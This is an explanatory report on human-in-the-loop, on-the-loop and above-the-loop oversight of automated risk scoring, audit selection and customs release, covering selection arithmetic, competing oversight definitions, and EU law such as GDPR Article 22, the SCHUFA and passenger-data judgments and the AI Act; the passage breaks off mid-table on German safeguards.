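# Human-in-the-loop and human-above-the-loop oversight of automated decisions in tax and customs administration

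## How tax and customs authorities turn declarations into decisions

Tax and customs administrations rely on people to tell them how much they owe. A taxpayer files a return, an importer files a declaration, and the administration accepts the figures or questions them. Officials can read only a small part of what arrives, so computers do much of the sorting. They compare the figures with other records, estimate which filings are wrong and pass some of them to a person. An official may oversee these systems by approving each decision before it takes effect (human-in-the-loop), by watching the system act and reversing individual decisions (human-on-the-loop), or by setting its rules and reviewing its results in aggregate (human-above-the-loop). How much each of these can achieve depends on where the official is placed in the process from filing to final decision.

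### A tax return

Suppose a restaurant owner files an income tax return showing sales of €80,000. She probably files it online. *Tax Administration 2025* (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development [OECD], 2025), which compares 58 national administrations, puts the share of returns filed electronically in 2023 at close to 90% for personal income tax and 99% for value added tax (VAT). Software checks her return for missing fields and sums that do not add up.

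Next, the system compares the owner's figures with what others have reported about her, a step called data matching. The OECD's *Compliance management* (2025) lists the usual sources: banks and payment companies, suppliers' electronic invoices, cash registers that transmit their records, other government agencies and foreign tax authorities. Say the card companies report €110,000 in payments to the restaurant. No official has looked at anything yet, and where a mismatch is simple, some administrations let the system write to the taxpayer and ask for a correction. Collecting data achieves little if nobody compares it. *Harnessing AI and data for tax administration*, a January 2026 brief by Mittra, Siwale and colleagues for the International Growth Centre, cites an analysis of Uganda's VAT returns. It found that the tax authority had not noticed that sellers and buyers reported different values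 for their trade with each other in 79% of the monthly records.

The mismatch then feeds into a risk score, an estimate of how likely a return is to be wrong or how much revenue checking it would recover. Software can compute a score for every return. The next step is audit selection, the choice of which taxpayers to examine, and practice varies. The ranked list may go straight to the audit teams, or an official may review it first and remove cases with an innocent explanation (the restaurant may have changed hands in June).

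The examination itself is mostly human work. An auditor asks for the books, questions the owner and decides what the sales really were, though software can influence that decision. *Understanding Artificial Intelligence in Tax and Customs Administration* (Aslett, González and colleagues, 2024), a technical note of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes a team of auditors whose system suggests both where to look and how large the adjustment should be. The amount seems large but reasonable, and they propose it. The taxpayer agrees at once, and the auditors wonder whether they should have looked more closely. The scenario is deliberately embellished but draws on what the note's six writers had observed in practice.

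An official then issues the assessment, the bill for the extra tax. A computer can impose a charge for late filing because the charge depends on a date, but a penalty for carelessness or fraud depends on what the taxpayer knew, which an official normally has to determine. The owner can object, usually to someone in the administration who did not handle the audit, and can then go to a tribunal or court. According to the OECD's *AI in Government*, Brazil uses software even at this stage, to group similar tax appeals and suggest text to the officers who deal with them.

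### An import declaration

An importer of shoes declares a tariff code, a value and a country of origin, because the duty depends on all three. Customs software checks the entries, calculates the duty and applies its risk rules and scores, often before the ship docks. It then assigns the shipment to a channel for immediate release, a document check or a physical inspection. For immediate release, this assignment is the whole decision. In the other channels, an officer reads the invoice and certificates or opens the container, then releases the goods, detains them, or corrects the code or value and charges more duty. After release, customs can examine the importer's records in a post-clearance audit, which resembles a tax audit. Penalties and appeals also work much as they do in tax, except that customs can seize the goods.

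Time presses harder here. A tax auditor can open a return months or years after filing, whereas a container that waits at the port costs its owner money every day. The volumes are also very large. The WCO's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025), from the World Customs Organization, gives regional counts that add up to about 870 million import declarations a year, against 511,059 customs officers. That is roughly 1,700 import declarations per officer, before counting exports or allowing for the many officers who do other work. (Europe accounts for 731 million of them, so the average describes no particular country well.)

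Countries differ in the details, but the work usually divides as follows.

| Step | Tax return | Import declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Validation and data matching | Software | Software |
| Risk score | Software | Software |
| Selection | Software ranks the cases; officials often settle the list | Software assigns the channel; officers can often change it |
| Examination | Auditor | Officer, sometimes with software that reads scanner images |
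| Assessment or release | Official after an audit; software for simple corrections | Software in the release channel; officer in the others |
| Penalty | Software for lateness; official for carelessness or fraud | Mostly officers |
| Appeal | Official, then a court | Official, then a court |

Acceptance without a human decision is easy to miss in such a table. If the restaurant's score had been low, its return would have stood as filed without any official deciding to accept it. The same is true of a shipment that the software releases. Most filings end this way, so a reviewer who works only on flagged cases never sees the errors in the rest.

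### Rules, learned scores and chatbots

Authorities use three kinds of software for this work, and expert rules are the oldest. Specialists describe the filings they have learned to distrust, such as a large VAT refund claim from a firm that registered two months ago, and the program flags every filing that matches. Many systems give a filing points for each rule it matches and add them up. An official can read such a rule, explain it to a taxpayer and change it in an afternoon, but fraudsters can also learn it.

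Machine learning works in the opposite direction, from cases to rules. The administration supplies a program with thousands of past returns and their audit results, and the program finds which combinations of facts went with errors. It then scores new returns by the same pattern. The score can reflect combinations that no specialist would have thought of, but it may be hard to explain, and it inherits the gaps in past audits, which cover only the cases that somebody chose to audit. Aslett and colleagues warn that learned tools may target some taxpayers unfairly and may overlook forms of fraud missing from the historical data. They date expert systems in tax and customs to the 1970s to 1990s and heavy investment in machine learning to the 2010s; current systems commonly combine the two.

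Generative chatbots run on large language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of writing to predict which words are likely to come next. Many older virtual assistants matched a question to a prepared answer, while a generative one composes a new answer each time, so it can handle unexpected questions but can also state something false in fluent prose. A wrong answer can enter the chain before filing, when a taxpayer relies on it to fill in the return. The usual statistics do not measure such errors. Mittra and colleagues report that the digital assistant of HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax and customs authority, had 5.48 million interactions in 2024 and that 62% of them did not need a human adviser. This is good evidence of saved staff time but weak evidence of accuracy, since a taxpayer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to ask for an adviser.

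### Measuring a score and choosing what to check

Suppose an administration receives 10,000 returns, of which 500 are wrong. Its system flags 400, and auditors find errors in 200 of those.

- The other 200 flagged returns are false positives: correct returns that the system flagged.
- The 300 wrong returns that it did not flag are false negatives.
- Precision is the share of flagged returns that are wrong, here 200 out of 400, or 50%.
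- Recall is the share of wrong returns that the system flagged, here 200 out of 500, or 40%.

Accuracy is a poor measure here. The system classified 9,500 of the 10,000 returns correctly (200 with errors and 9,300 without), so it was 95% accurate, but a system that flagged nothing would have been equally accurate.

Improving either precision or recall tends to worsen the other. If the administration lowers the threshold and flags 1,000 returns, it might catch 300 of the wrong ones. Recall then rises to 60%, but precision falls to 30%, and the list includes 700 honest taxpayers. Precision is also easier to measure than recall. Auditors can calculate precision from the cases they check, provided they judge each one correctly, but recall also depends on errors in returns that nobody opened. The example assumes 500 wrong returns, but a real administration has to estimate that number, typically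 through random audits, which are checks of cases drawn by chance.

Neither measure takes account of money. The basic rule of selection does:

expected yield = (probability of error × amount at stake) − cost of checking

The administration ranks its cases by this figure and works down the list until it runs out of staff or reaches cases that would cost more to check than they would bring in. Four hypothetical cases illustrate the rule's effects.

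| Case | Probability of error | Amount at stake | Cost of checking | Expected yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | €1,000 | €300 | €500 |
| B | 10% | €50,000 | €2,000 | €3,000 |
| C | 40% | €6,000 | €400 | €2,000 |
| D | 5% | €4,000 | €300 | −€100 |

The administration can check two returns and chooses B and C. It leaves out A, the return most likely to be wrong, and audits B even though it expects such an audit to find nothing nine times out of ten. Choosing by probability of error would have selected A and C, raising expected precision from 25% to 60% but reducing the yield from €5,000 to €2,500. A selection system's hit rate therefore does not prove whether the system is good or bad. An official who reviews B and thinks it looks fine may be right, but removing it from the list may still be a mistake.

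When checks differ in length, an administration that is short of hours rather than money should refine the rule and rank checks by yield per hour. If an auditor's time costs €50 an hour and is the only cost, B takes 40 hours and C takes 8, so B brings in €75 an hour and C brings in €250.

One method in the OECD's collection of examples models each phase of an investigation with its own probability distribution, then combines these into a score for the investigation's overall profitability. The amount at stake matters greatly in practice because a few taxpayers owe so much. Large taxpayer offices manage 2.7% of corporate taxpayers on average and account for about 44% of net revenue, and many administrations give these firms their own teams.

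Authorities also have aims besides raising revenue. An audit may deter other taxpayers from misreporting, and if small cases are never checked, the people who file them learn that they can misreport safely. Customs officers also look for weapons, drugs and counterfeit goods, regardless of any unpaid duty. Before a formula can rank cases for these aims, someone has to judge how much missing one would matter, because that can't be determined from data alone.

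### How many administrations use AI

Published adoption figures disagree, mostly because they describe different groups of countries and count different things.

| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Survey on Revenue Administration, 2023 data (OECD) | 58 tax administrations | 69% use AI; another 24% are implementing it |
| Inventory of Tax Technology Initiatives, latest edition as of November 2024 (Aslett and colleagues) | 80 tax administrations | 55% (44) report some use |
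| The same inventory, in a January 2026 brief with no survey year beside the figure (Mittra and colleagues) | No number beside the figure | 48.5% use AI |

The "over 90%" figure in the OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026) is also for 2023, and it includes administrations that were still implementing AI as well as those already using it. The gap between 69% and the two lower figures probably reflects the mix of countries. Stenbøg's *The Use of AI in Tax Administrations* (2026) reports that the inventory covers 108 administrations, compared with 58 in the OECD's series, and Aslett and colleagues note that advanced economies report more use. Despite these differences, use has clearly grown, since the share in the OECD's series was 9% in 2016.

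In its figures for 2024 on how tax administrations use AI, the OECD reports that 74.4% used it to detect evasion and fraud and 64.1% to assess risk. Stenbøg adds that 59% used it for virtual assistants, somewhat over 40% to help officials make administrative decisions, and a similar share to recommend actions. Allowing for rounding, all these shares correspond to whole numbers out of 39, so they probably describe only the administrations that already use AI. The shares of all administrations would then be lower.

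Customs administrations were behind tax administrations in adopting AI. The WCO (2024) surveyed its 186 members from April to June 2024, and 116 replied. Twelve had fully deployed AI or machine learning, 43 were developing or piloting it, and 45 were considering it. Full deployment is a stricter test than the "some use" counted in the tax inventory, and some of the pilots will have gone live since. When asked what support they needed, 97 members named technical skills, 72 named IT policy and governance, and 32 named ethical considerations.

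## What in the loop, on the loop and above the loop mean

A customs office that uses software to decide which containers may leave the port can place its staff in the loop, on the loop or above it.

- In the loop: the software only recommends releasing a container, which stays in the port until an officer has made or approved the decision.
- On the loop: the software releases the container by default, but an officer watching the queue can stop or reverse that single decision.
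- Above the loop: a manager sets the system's aims and rules, including the risk score that triggers an inspection. She studies what the month's inspections found as a whole and can move the threshold or stop the system.

These positions differ in how the workload grows with traffic. An officer in the loop acts on every decision, so her work doubles when traffic doubles. An officer on the loop can watch many decisions at once, but she can give each one less attention as traffic grows. The workload of a manager above the loop hardly depends on traffic. However, a manager who sees only monthly totals can't help an importer whose shoes the software wrongly held.

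### Competing vocabularies

Writers on the subject don't agree on these terms. Aslett and colleagues, in their IMF note on tax and customs, use only two of them. In the loop, people may take a direct part in all final decisions. On the loop, they have more of an oversight role, fine-tuning the AI and stepping in only on higher-level, critical decisions. "On the loop" therefore covers both an analyst who retunes a risk score every quarter and a senior officer who intervenes in one large case, although they see different things and can correct different errors. "Stepping in" is also ambiguous. The senior officer is in the loop for a case worth over €1 million if the software can't settle it until she approves, but on the loop if it would go ahead without her.

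The note also lists 36 illustrative uses of AI, half in tax and half in customs, and marks 18 of them as suitable for human involvement. A tick can mean either in the loop or on the loop, so an administration can't tell from the list which one to build. The ticks broadly follow the note's risk ratings, covering seven of the nine high-risk uses, all seven medium-risk uses and four of the 20 low-risk ones. The two high-risk uses without a tick are the collection of social media data about taxpayers and the risk profiling of passengers. Virtual assistants, which the note rates as low risk, have no tick either. Aslett and colleagues consider human involvement important where an administration may be tempted to "automate and forget", such as when assigning shipments to customs channels.

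Other vocabularies have a separate term for people who direct the system as a whole. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, written by an expert group, name human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes human-in-command as people determining how the AI functions at a high level, which is close to human-above-the-loop. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes it as ultimate authority over the system. It also ties "on the loop" to low-risk systems, whereas the IMF note suggests being in or on the loop mainly for riskier ones.

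Singapore's data protection authority, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), prefers "human-over-the-loop". The second edition of its *Model AI Governance Framework* (2020) explains the term by the person's supervisory role. A supervisor may watch single decisions or only review totals, so "over" can come close to either "on" or "above". *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) uses "in/on the loop" most broadly, applying it to the whole life of a system, from its requirements to its governance, so that the terms hardly distinguish anything.

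Some of the confusion about "human in the loop" comes from the term's history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three fields. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the person's responses help to train the model. A tax auditor whose findings go into the next version of the risk score may be in the loop in the machine-learning sense without approving anything.

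No tax or customs authority appears to use "above the loop" for its own arrangements, although the work it describes, setting thresholds and reviewing results, is ordinary management. Officials usually say "in the loop", sometimes loosely. The WCO's *Detailed Report on the Adoption of AI and ML in Customs* (2026) applies the phrase to officers who review and validate AI recommendations, but under the same heading it lists as a benefit that AI handles routine tasks and frees officers for complex cases. If the software completes those tasks by itself, no officer is in the loop for them.

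### A gate or a switch

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose defining these terms by what causes the decision rather than by the spatial picture. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent, modify or override them. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

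If containers pile up while the officer at the port is at lunch, she is in the loop. If the software gives her ten minutes to object and then releases them all, she is on the loop. Her screen may look the same in both designs. Baum and Laux point out that an influential scale of automation, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, places these designs next to each other as levels 5 and 6, as if the software only became slightly more independent. Baum and Laux think the person's role changes in kind between the two levels.

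Their "on the loop" has three modes, which differ in timing:

- Synchronous: a person can intervene before a decision takes effect, even if she reviews decisions in batches.
- Asynchronous: she reviews logs or weekly results afterwards and changes how the system will treat future cases.
- Anticipatory: she sets limits in advance and revises them in the light of what the system does.

The asynchronous and anticipatory modes together cover most of what human-above-the-loop means. Baum and Laux count a choice as anticipatory oversight only if someone can revise it during the system's life, and otherwise class it as design. By that standard, a manager who can adjust the inspection threshold oversees the system, but a supplier who fixed it permanently does not.

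The scheme does not fit well with the common case of an official who cancels a mistaken tax bill a week after it went out. The official corrects a single decision, as someone on the loop does, but only after it has taken effect. This may be good enough in tax, since the administration can refund the money. Reversing a decision is less useful in customs, because a container that has left the port is harder to recover.

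### Which decision the label describes

The label also depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. Baum and Laux illustrate this with a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver objects. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to intervene, but a person might adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

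A tax case splits up in the same way. Suppose that the restaurant in the previous section files late and that its declared sales fall short of its card receipts. The administration might handle it like this:

| Decision | How it comes about | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to audit the restaurant | Software sends the highest-ranked returns straight to the audit teams; a manager sets the number and reviews the yield | Above the loop |
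| How much extra tax it owes | Software suggests an amount; an auditor has to issue the bill | In the loop |
| Whether to charge it for filing late | Software issues the charge unless an official watching the queue stops it | On the loop |

A person decided the restaurant owner's tax bill, but no person decided to audit her. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Artificial intelligence in automated decision making in tax administration* (2024), which concerns the British tax authority, defines automated decision-making as any decision or process made wholly or partly without human intervention. Under that definition, the restaurant's case as a whole counts as automated, even though an auditor was involved.

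This matters to the owner even if the auditor does an excellent job. An audit takes up her time and may require an accountant even if the auditor concludes that she owes nothing, so a careful decision about the bill can't make up for a poor choice of whom to audit. Saying that a system has a human in the loop is therefore incomplete without specifying which decision the human is involved in.

### Whether routine approval is oversight

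Baum and Laux conclude from their distinction that a person who routinely approves every output is in the loop but isn't overseeing anything. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) has already adopted this view, though its adoption is not a test of the definition.

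An official who acts as a gate, so that no audit can start without her approval, changes the result only if she rejects some cases. In the earlier example, 400 returns were flagged and 200 of them contained errors. If the official approves all 400, auditors examine 200 honest taxpayers, as they would have done without her. If she instead reads the files and rejects 90 returns, 80 of them correct and ten with errors, auditors carry out 310 audits and find errors in 190. Her review raises precision from 50% to 61% and spares 80 honest taxpayers an audit, but misses ten errors.

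So Baum and Laux are right that a required approval gives no protection by itself. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own data protection authority, argues similarly in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that if an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it (automation bias), the process is in effect automated. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to treat the system as if it were operating autonomously. The EDPS does not interpret the law in that document, and what the law requires is a separate question.

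Baum and Laux also make a stronger claim, that oversight always belongs on the loop because an overseer stands outside the process. The official who struck out 90 returns is awkward for this claim, since she reduced harm while doing the very job that the process can't run without. Their answer is that one person can hold two roles: she is a working part of the process when she passes cases along and its overseer when she checks the software. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a radiologist in this position, who uses a diagnostic system, overrides its mistakes and reports recurring ones to people at a higher level. (Baum is an author of both papers, so their agreement is not independent support.)

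The answer is consistent, but it makes the stronger claim depend largely on how one counts roles. For an administration, it is more useful to know that the roles can conflict. An official who has to keep 20 auditors supplied with cases has a reason not to look too hard for grounds to remove cases. Baum and Laux suggest having an independent person review overall patterns, or designing the system to show where the official's judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

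Approval rates alone don't show whether officials are reviewing cases. An official who approved every case last week may have read none of them, or may have read them all and found nothing to correct. Baum and Laux accept that much of good oversight consists of watching carefully without intervening.

### Meaningful control over a ranked list

Meaningful human control means control by people who understand the system well enough, and have the time, authority and means, to change what it does. Suppose an audit officer receives 60 returns every Monday, ranked by expected yield, and has two hours to choose 20 for her auditors. A restaurant's return ranks seventh. She can strike it off, so she has some control, but how meaningful that control is depends on how well she understands the ranking and whether she has enough time and authority to depart from it.

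In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful control. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons that matter to the people it should serve. The second, tracing, requires that one can trace an outcome back to at least one person who understands what the system does and can properly answer for it.

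The officer can repair some failures of tracking but not others. If the restaurant changed hands in June, that may explain the mismatch between sales and card receipts. A score that contains no information on ownership can't reflect this, but the officer can take it into account if she finds out. If the administration also wants to deter small-scale evasion but the score counts only money, small cases may never reach her list, and someone has to change the score to fix that.

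Tracing fails if the officer doesn't know what drives the score, the analysts who built it don't know how she uses it, and the manager knows only the monthly yield. All of them contributed to the restaurant's audit, but none can explain it to the owner. The officer may still get the blame because her name is on the file. *AI and Human Oversight* repeats a warning from medicine about such a "moral crumple zone", in which people become scapegoats for an opaque system's failures.

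Tracking concerns the whole system, including the people around it, so in principle a system could satisfy it even if nobody approved individual cases. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus instead on the overseer in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take risk reduction as the main purpose of oversight and argue that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions.

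- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference. Striking off the restaurant is no real power if the software puts it back on the list next Monday.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what would reduce it. Two hours for 60 returns allows two minutes each, perhaps enough to read a score but hardly enough to discover a change of ownership.
- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out, which requires her to stay attentive through the sixtieth return.
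- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risks, with due regard to the other interests involved. A bonus that depends on audit yield could pull her the other way.

The administration's procedures can strengthen or weaken these conditions. Sterz and colleagues point out that seeing a system's output first can anchor a person's judgment, and that one remedy is to show it only after she has formed her own view. They also warn that an official who must file a report whenever she overrides the system may leave an error uncorrected if she expects trouble justifying the change. But the administration still needs records of overrides, because a taxpayer might bribe an official to remove him from an audit list. The WCO says that human validation needs a robust integrity policy to limit bias and corruption.

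Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately set no general threshold, because contexts differ. An administration can therefore use their conditions to decide where to look for problems, but not to determine whether two minutes per return is enough. For that, it would have to measure how many errors officers catch at different speeds. The conditions also apply only to the returns an officer can reach. If the software ranked a fraudulent return 61st, too low for her to reach, she could meet all four conditions and still miss it.

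### The humanwashing objection

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would prefer to stop using the loop as a metaphor for decision systems. They coin the title word by analogy with greenwashing, to describe organisations that mention a human in the loop to make a system sound safe without showing what that person does.

Part of their case concerns the word "loop". A remotely operated robot has a real loop, in which sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine, and a person can join the circuit. Wilson and colleagues see no such return path in decision systems, where information arrives from many sources and the outcome doesn't routinely go back to them. They add that the everyday expression "keep me in the loop" is about information and carries no expectation of action. An official who receives a weekly email listing the returns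 selected for audit is in the loop in this sense, even if he can't remove any of them. The metaphor also reduces many differences, such as who acts first and what each party can see, to a person's position relative to the loop.

Wilson and colleagues allow one exception. When people's feedback improves a model's decisions, the learning process is a loop, but they consider such systems far from deployment in consequential settings and say that learning loops aren't designed for oversight. Tax and customs administrations already have a slower version of this loop, because the results of audits and inspections can go into the training data for the next risk score. It works badly because an audit may take months and returns that nobody audits provide no feedback. Wilson and colleagues are right that learning is different from oversight, because improving later scores doesn't help a taxpayer whom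 the software has already wrongly selected.

Their claim that loops don't fit decision systems is also too strong because oversight itself can be modelled as a control loop. In Gaube and colleagues' model, people monitor a system, assess the risks, decide whether to intervene and use feedback on the effects to adjust what they do. A manager who lowers an inspection threshold, checks what the extra inspections find and adjusts it again is working this way. An officer who approves a case and never learns what the audit found lacks that feedback, so the manager "above" the loop may have a better claim to be in one.

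There are also practical reasons to keep the terms. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) describes them as useful in regulated institutions but says they express only part of what oversight involves. An administration that buys software or writes job descriptions can use "in the loop" and "on the loop", once it has defined them, to specify briefly whether a shipment waits for an officer or leaves unless she objects. The terms are far less informative in a public assurance. A one-line item in International Tax Review's *The challenges of implementing AI-based solutions in tax authorities’ decision-making processes* reports that the French administration keeps a human in the loop whenever it uses AI to look for undeclared pools and verandas. From that phrase alone, a homeowner can't tell whether an official checks each suspected pool or only signs the bill. Wilson and colleagues would ask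 who the human in the loop is, what she can see, when she can intervene and whether her intervention makes any difference.

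## Where the law requires a human

European law generally allows a tax authority to let software issue a tax bill without an official approving it first, if legislation permits this and the taxpayer can have a person intervene afterwards. The law is less settled on using software to choose whom to audit, because a risk score may or may not count as a decision about the taxpayer.

### Article 22 and its exception for tax

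The main European rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2023, case C-634/21), better known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. The Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an authority can breach it even if nobody complains.

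The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. Tax authorities need the last of these exceptions because taxation is not based on a contract. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, mentions monitoring and preventing tax evasion as a purpose for which legislation may authorise such decisions.

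Legislation that authorises automated decisions must also protect the taxpayer. Article 22 expressly provides a right to human intervention only for decisions based on contract or consent. For decisions authorised by law, it requires "suitable measures". The Court has held that the legislation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and challenge the decision. It must also oblige the authority to use appropriate statistical methods, minimise errors and prevent discrimination.

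Suppose software bills the restaurant owner for a full year's card receipts, although she bought the restaurant in June. Nobody had to approve the bill, but an official must be able to hear her explanation and change it. This resembles human-on-the-loop oversight, except that the owner has to notice the mistake. It works for errors that taxpayers spot and think worth disputing, but not for errors in their favour or wrong bills they pay without checking.

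Article 22 protects only natural persons, so a sole trader who imports shoes can invoke it but a shoe company can't. This makes it less useful in customs, where companies lodge many of the declarations.

### When a score is already the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

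The Court held that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when the score plays a determining role in whether a loan is granted, even if somebody else takes the final step. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could call its score mere preparation and would not have to explain it to the applicant. The bank would have to give her an explanation but would generally lack the information to do so.

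A tax score can play a similar role if the highest-ranked returns go straight to the audit teams. But the Court did not consider audits, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides.

The argument for applying Article 22 starts from the Court's broad definition of a decision, which includes a "measure" that significantly affects someone without changing her legal position. An audit can do that even if it finds nothing. Recital 71 supports the same reading because it mentions legislation that authorises the monitoring of tax evasion, which would be unnecessary if such monitoring could never fall under the prohibition. The explanation problem can also recur inside a tax authority, when the auditor sent to the restaurant doesn't know why it was selected.

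On the narrower reading, an audit only opens an inquiry. The auditor may find that the owner owes nothing, and an official hears her before deciding on any bill. A refused loan, by contrast, is a result in itself. The Court also tied its concern about circumvention to a situation with three parties. A tax authority usually both produces the score and acts on it, so the taxpayer can question a single body that holds all the information. Recital 71 may refer to other measures, such as software that automatically blocks a suspicious refund.

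The wider reading is more convincing for long audits that follow almost automatically from a score. The three-party argument explains why the Court worried about a gap in protection, but it doesn't make an audit less burdensome. The narrower reading is stronger where the software only prompts a letter asking for one invoice, or where officials actually decide the final list. If the official in the earlier example approves all 400 flagged returns, the score still plays a determining role. If she reads the files and removes 90, she has changed the outcome in more than a fifth of the cases, and it is hard to argue that the software decided. The Court did not say at what percentage a score stops being decisive.

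Even on the wider reading, tax authorities could continue to use scores if legislation authorised this and contained the safeguards. They would also owe taxpayers meaningful information about the logic involved. This duty to explain would be a bigger problem than the duty to involve a human for an authority that wants to keep its risk factors secret.

### What an individual review has to involve

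Article 22 gives officials little guidance on how to review automated results. The Court was more specific in its June 2022 judgment on passenger data, *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19). The case concerned a directive under which national units compare air passengers' booking data with databases and preset criteria to find terrorists and serious criminals. Staff must review every match individually, by non-automated means, before the unit passes it on for further action.

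The Court held that a country must give these reviewers clear and precise rules, including objective criteria for checking whether a match is sound and free of discrimination. The reviewers must keep records that let others check their work. If a reviewer's conclusion differs from the software's result, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that could change the assessment criteria or their weights without human intervention, partly because it might be impossible to find out why such a system had flagged someone.

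The judgment thus requires a reviewer in the loop for every match and people above the loop who keep control of the criteria. It does not bind a tax authority that ranks returns for ordinary audits, because the directive covers only terrorism and serious crime. It is still a demanding standard for any authority that claims to review its cases individually. To meet it, the audit officer who has two hours for 60 returns would need written criteria for striking a return off, time to record her reasons, and certainty that nobody would put the return back because its score was high.

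### The AI Act and its gap for tax and customs

The EU's AI Act attaches its duties to systems according to their purpose. Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems to allow such oversight. The article's fourth paragraph, which the law firms Mishcon de Reya and activemind.legal reproduce, lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do:

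- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

A person can have all these abilities while the system acts unless someone intervenes, so Article 14 does not generally require a human in the loop. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where as a rule two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

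Most tax and customs systems are exempt from even these duties. Recital 59 of the Act excludes systems for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities from the high-risk category for law enforcement. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this to a customs system that helps officers assess whether goods comply with rules on matters such as food safety or intellectual property. The system is not high-risk under the law-enforcement heading because it flags possible non-compliance and does not investigate crimes.

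The classification depends on what the system is used for, not on which authority uses it. If customs officers also use it to detect criminal offences, it becomes high-risk once it matches one of the uses listed in the Act, such as profiling people during a criminal investigation. A country can't always avoid this by calling an offence administrative. The Commission points out that "criminal offence" has its own meaning in EU law, and that courts also look at the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty. A system that only finds tax returns to correct is probably not high-risk, but it may be if it also finds people to punish.

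The exclusion in recital 59 applies only to the Act's high-risk heading for law enforcement. A separate heading covers systems that evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, and some tax administrations pay such benefits, as the Dutch one did in its childcare benefits affair. An authority could therefore have full Article 14 duties for a benefits score but none for an audit score that works in much the same way.

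Adding a human does not move a system out of the high-risk class. In the Commission's view, the official's role matters only as evidence that the software performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work a person has already completed. Even then, a system that falls under a listed use and profiles people stays high-risk. This seems right, because an authority could otherwise avoid the duty of effective oversight by appointing an ineffective overseer.

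The guidelines may still change. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

Rizzo and Hassan (2024), in *AI Risk Management in Tax Audits*, object to the low classification and want lawmakers to put tax systems in the high-risk group. They fear that poorly trained officials will rely too much on scores and so be less likely to notice bias and opacity. These dangers are the same whether an audit ends in a corrected bill or a prosecution, so the objection is a strong one for audit selection. In the Act's defence, a person wrongly suspected of a crime may lose her liberty, while an administrative error usually costs money that the state can return. Taxpayers also keep their rights under the GDPR, though Article 22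 may not cover the score.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the high-risk duties do not apply to the uses discussed here until 2 December 2027. A system already in service by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A customs fraud unit that installed a profiling tool in 2026 and made no significant changes to its design could therefore use it for about four years without following Article 14.

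Two other changes in the Omnibus affect ordinary tax scores. The original Act required organisations to ensure that staff who use AI know enough about it, whatever the system's risk class. Organisations now only have to take measures that support such knowledge. The Omnibus also extends a permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The permission used to cover only providers of high-risk systems, but now also covers organisations that use other AI systems. It could help a manager above the loop find out whether a score singles out a minority, which is hard to notice for officials who see one file at a time.

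### Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands

European countries have to fill in what the GDPR leaves open, and Germany has done so in detail. Section 155(4) of its Fiscal Code lets tax authorities issue, correct and revoke assessments fully automatically, unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. A taxpayer can supply that reason by writing an explanation in the free-text field of her return, which an official must then handle. The restaurant owner could use the field to mention that she took over in June, and an official would see this before the bill went out.

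Section 88(5) allows automated risk management systems to determine which cases need checking, subject to four safeguards, which Daly sets out in *Artificial Intelligence, the Rule of Law and Public Administration* (2024). The safeguards give officials different roles and catch different errors.

| Safeguard | Position of the officials | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
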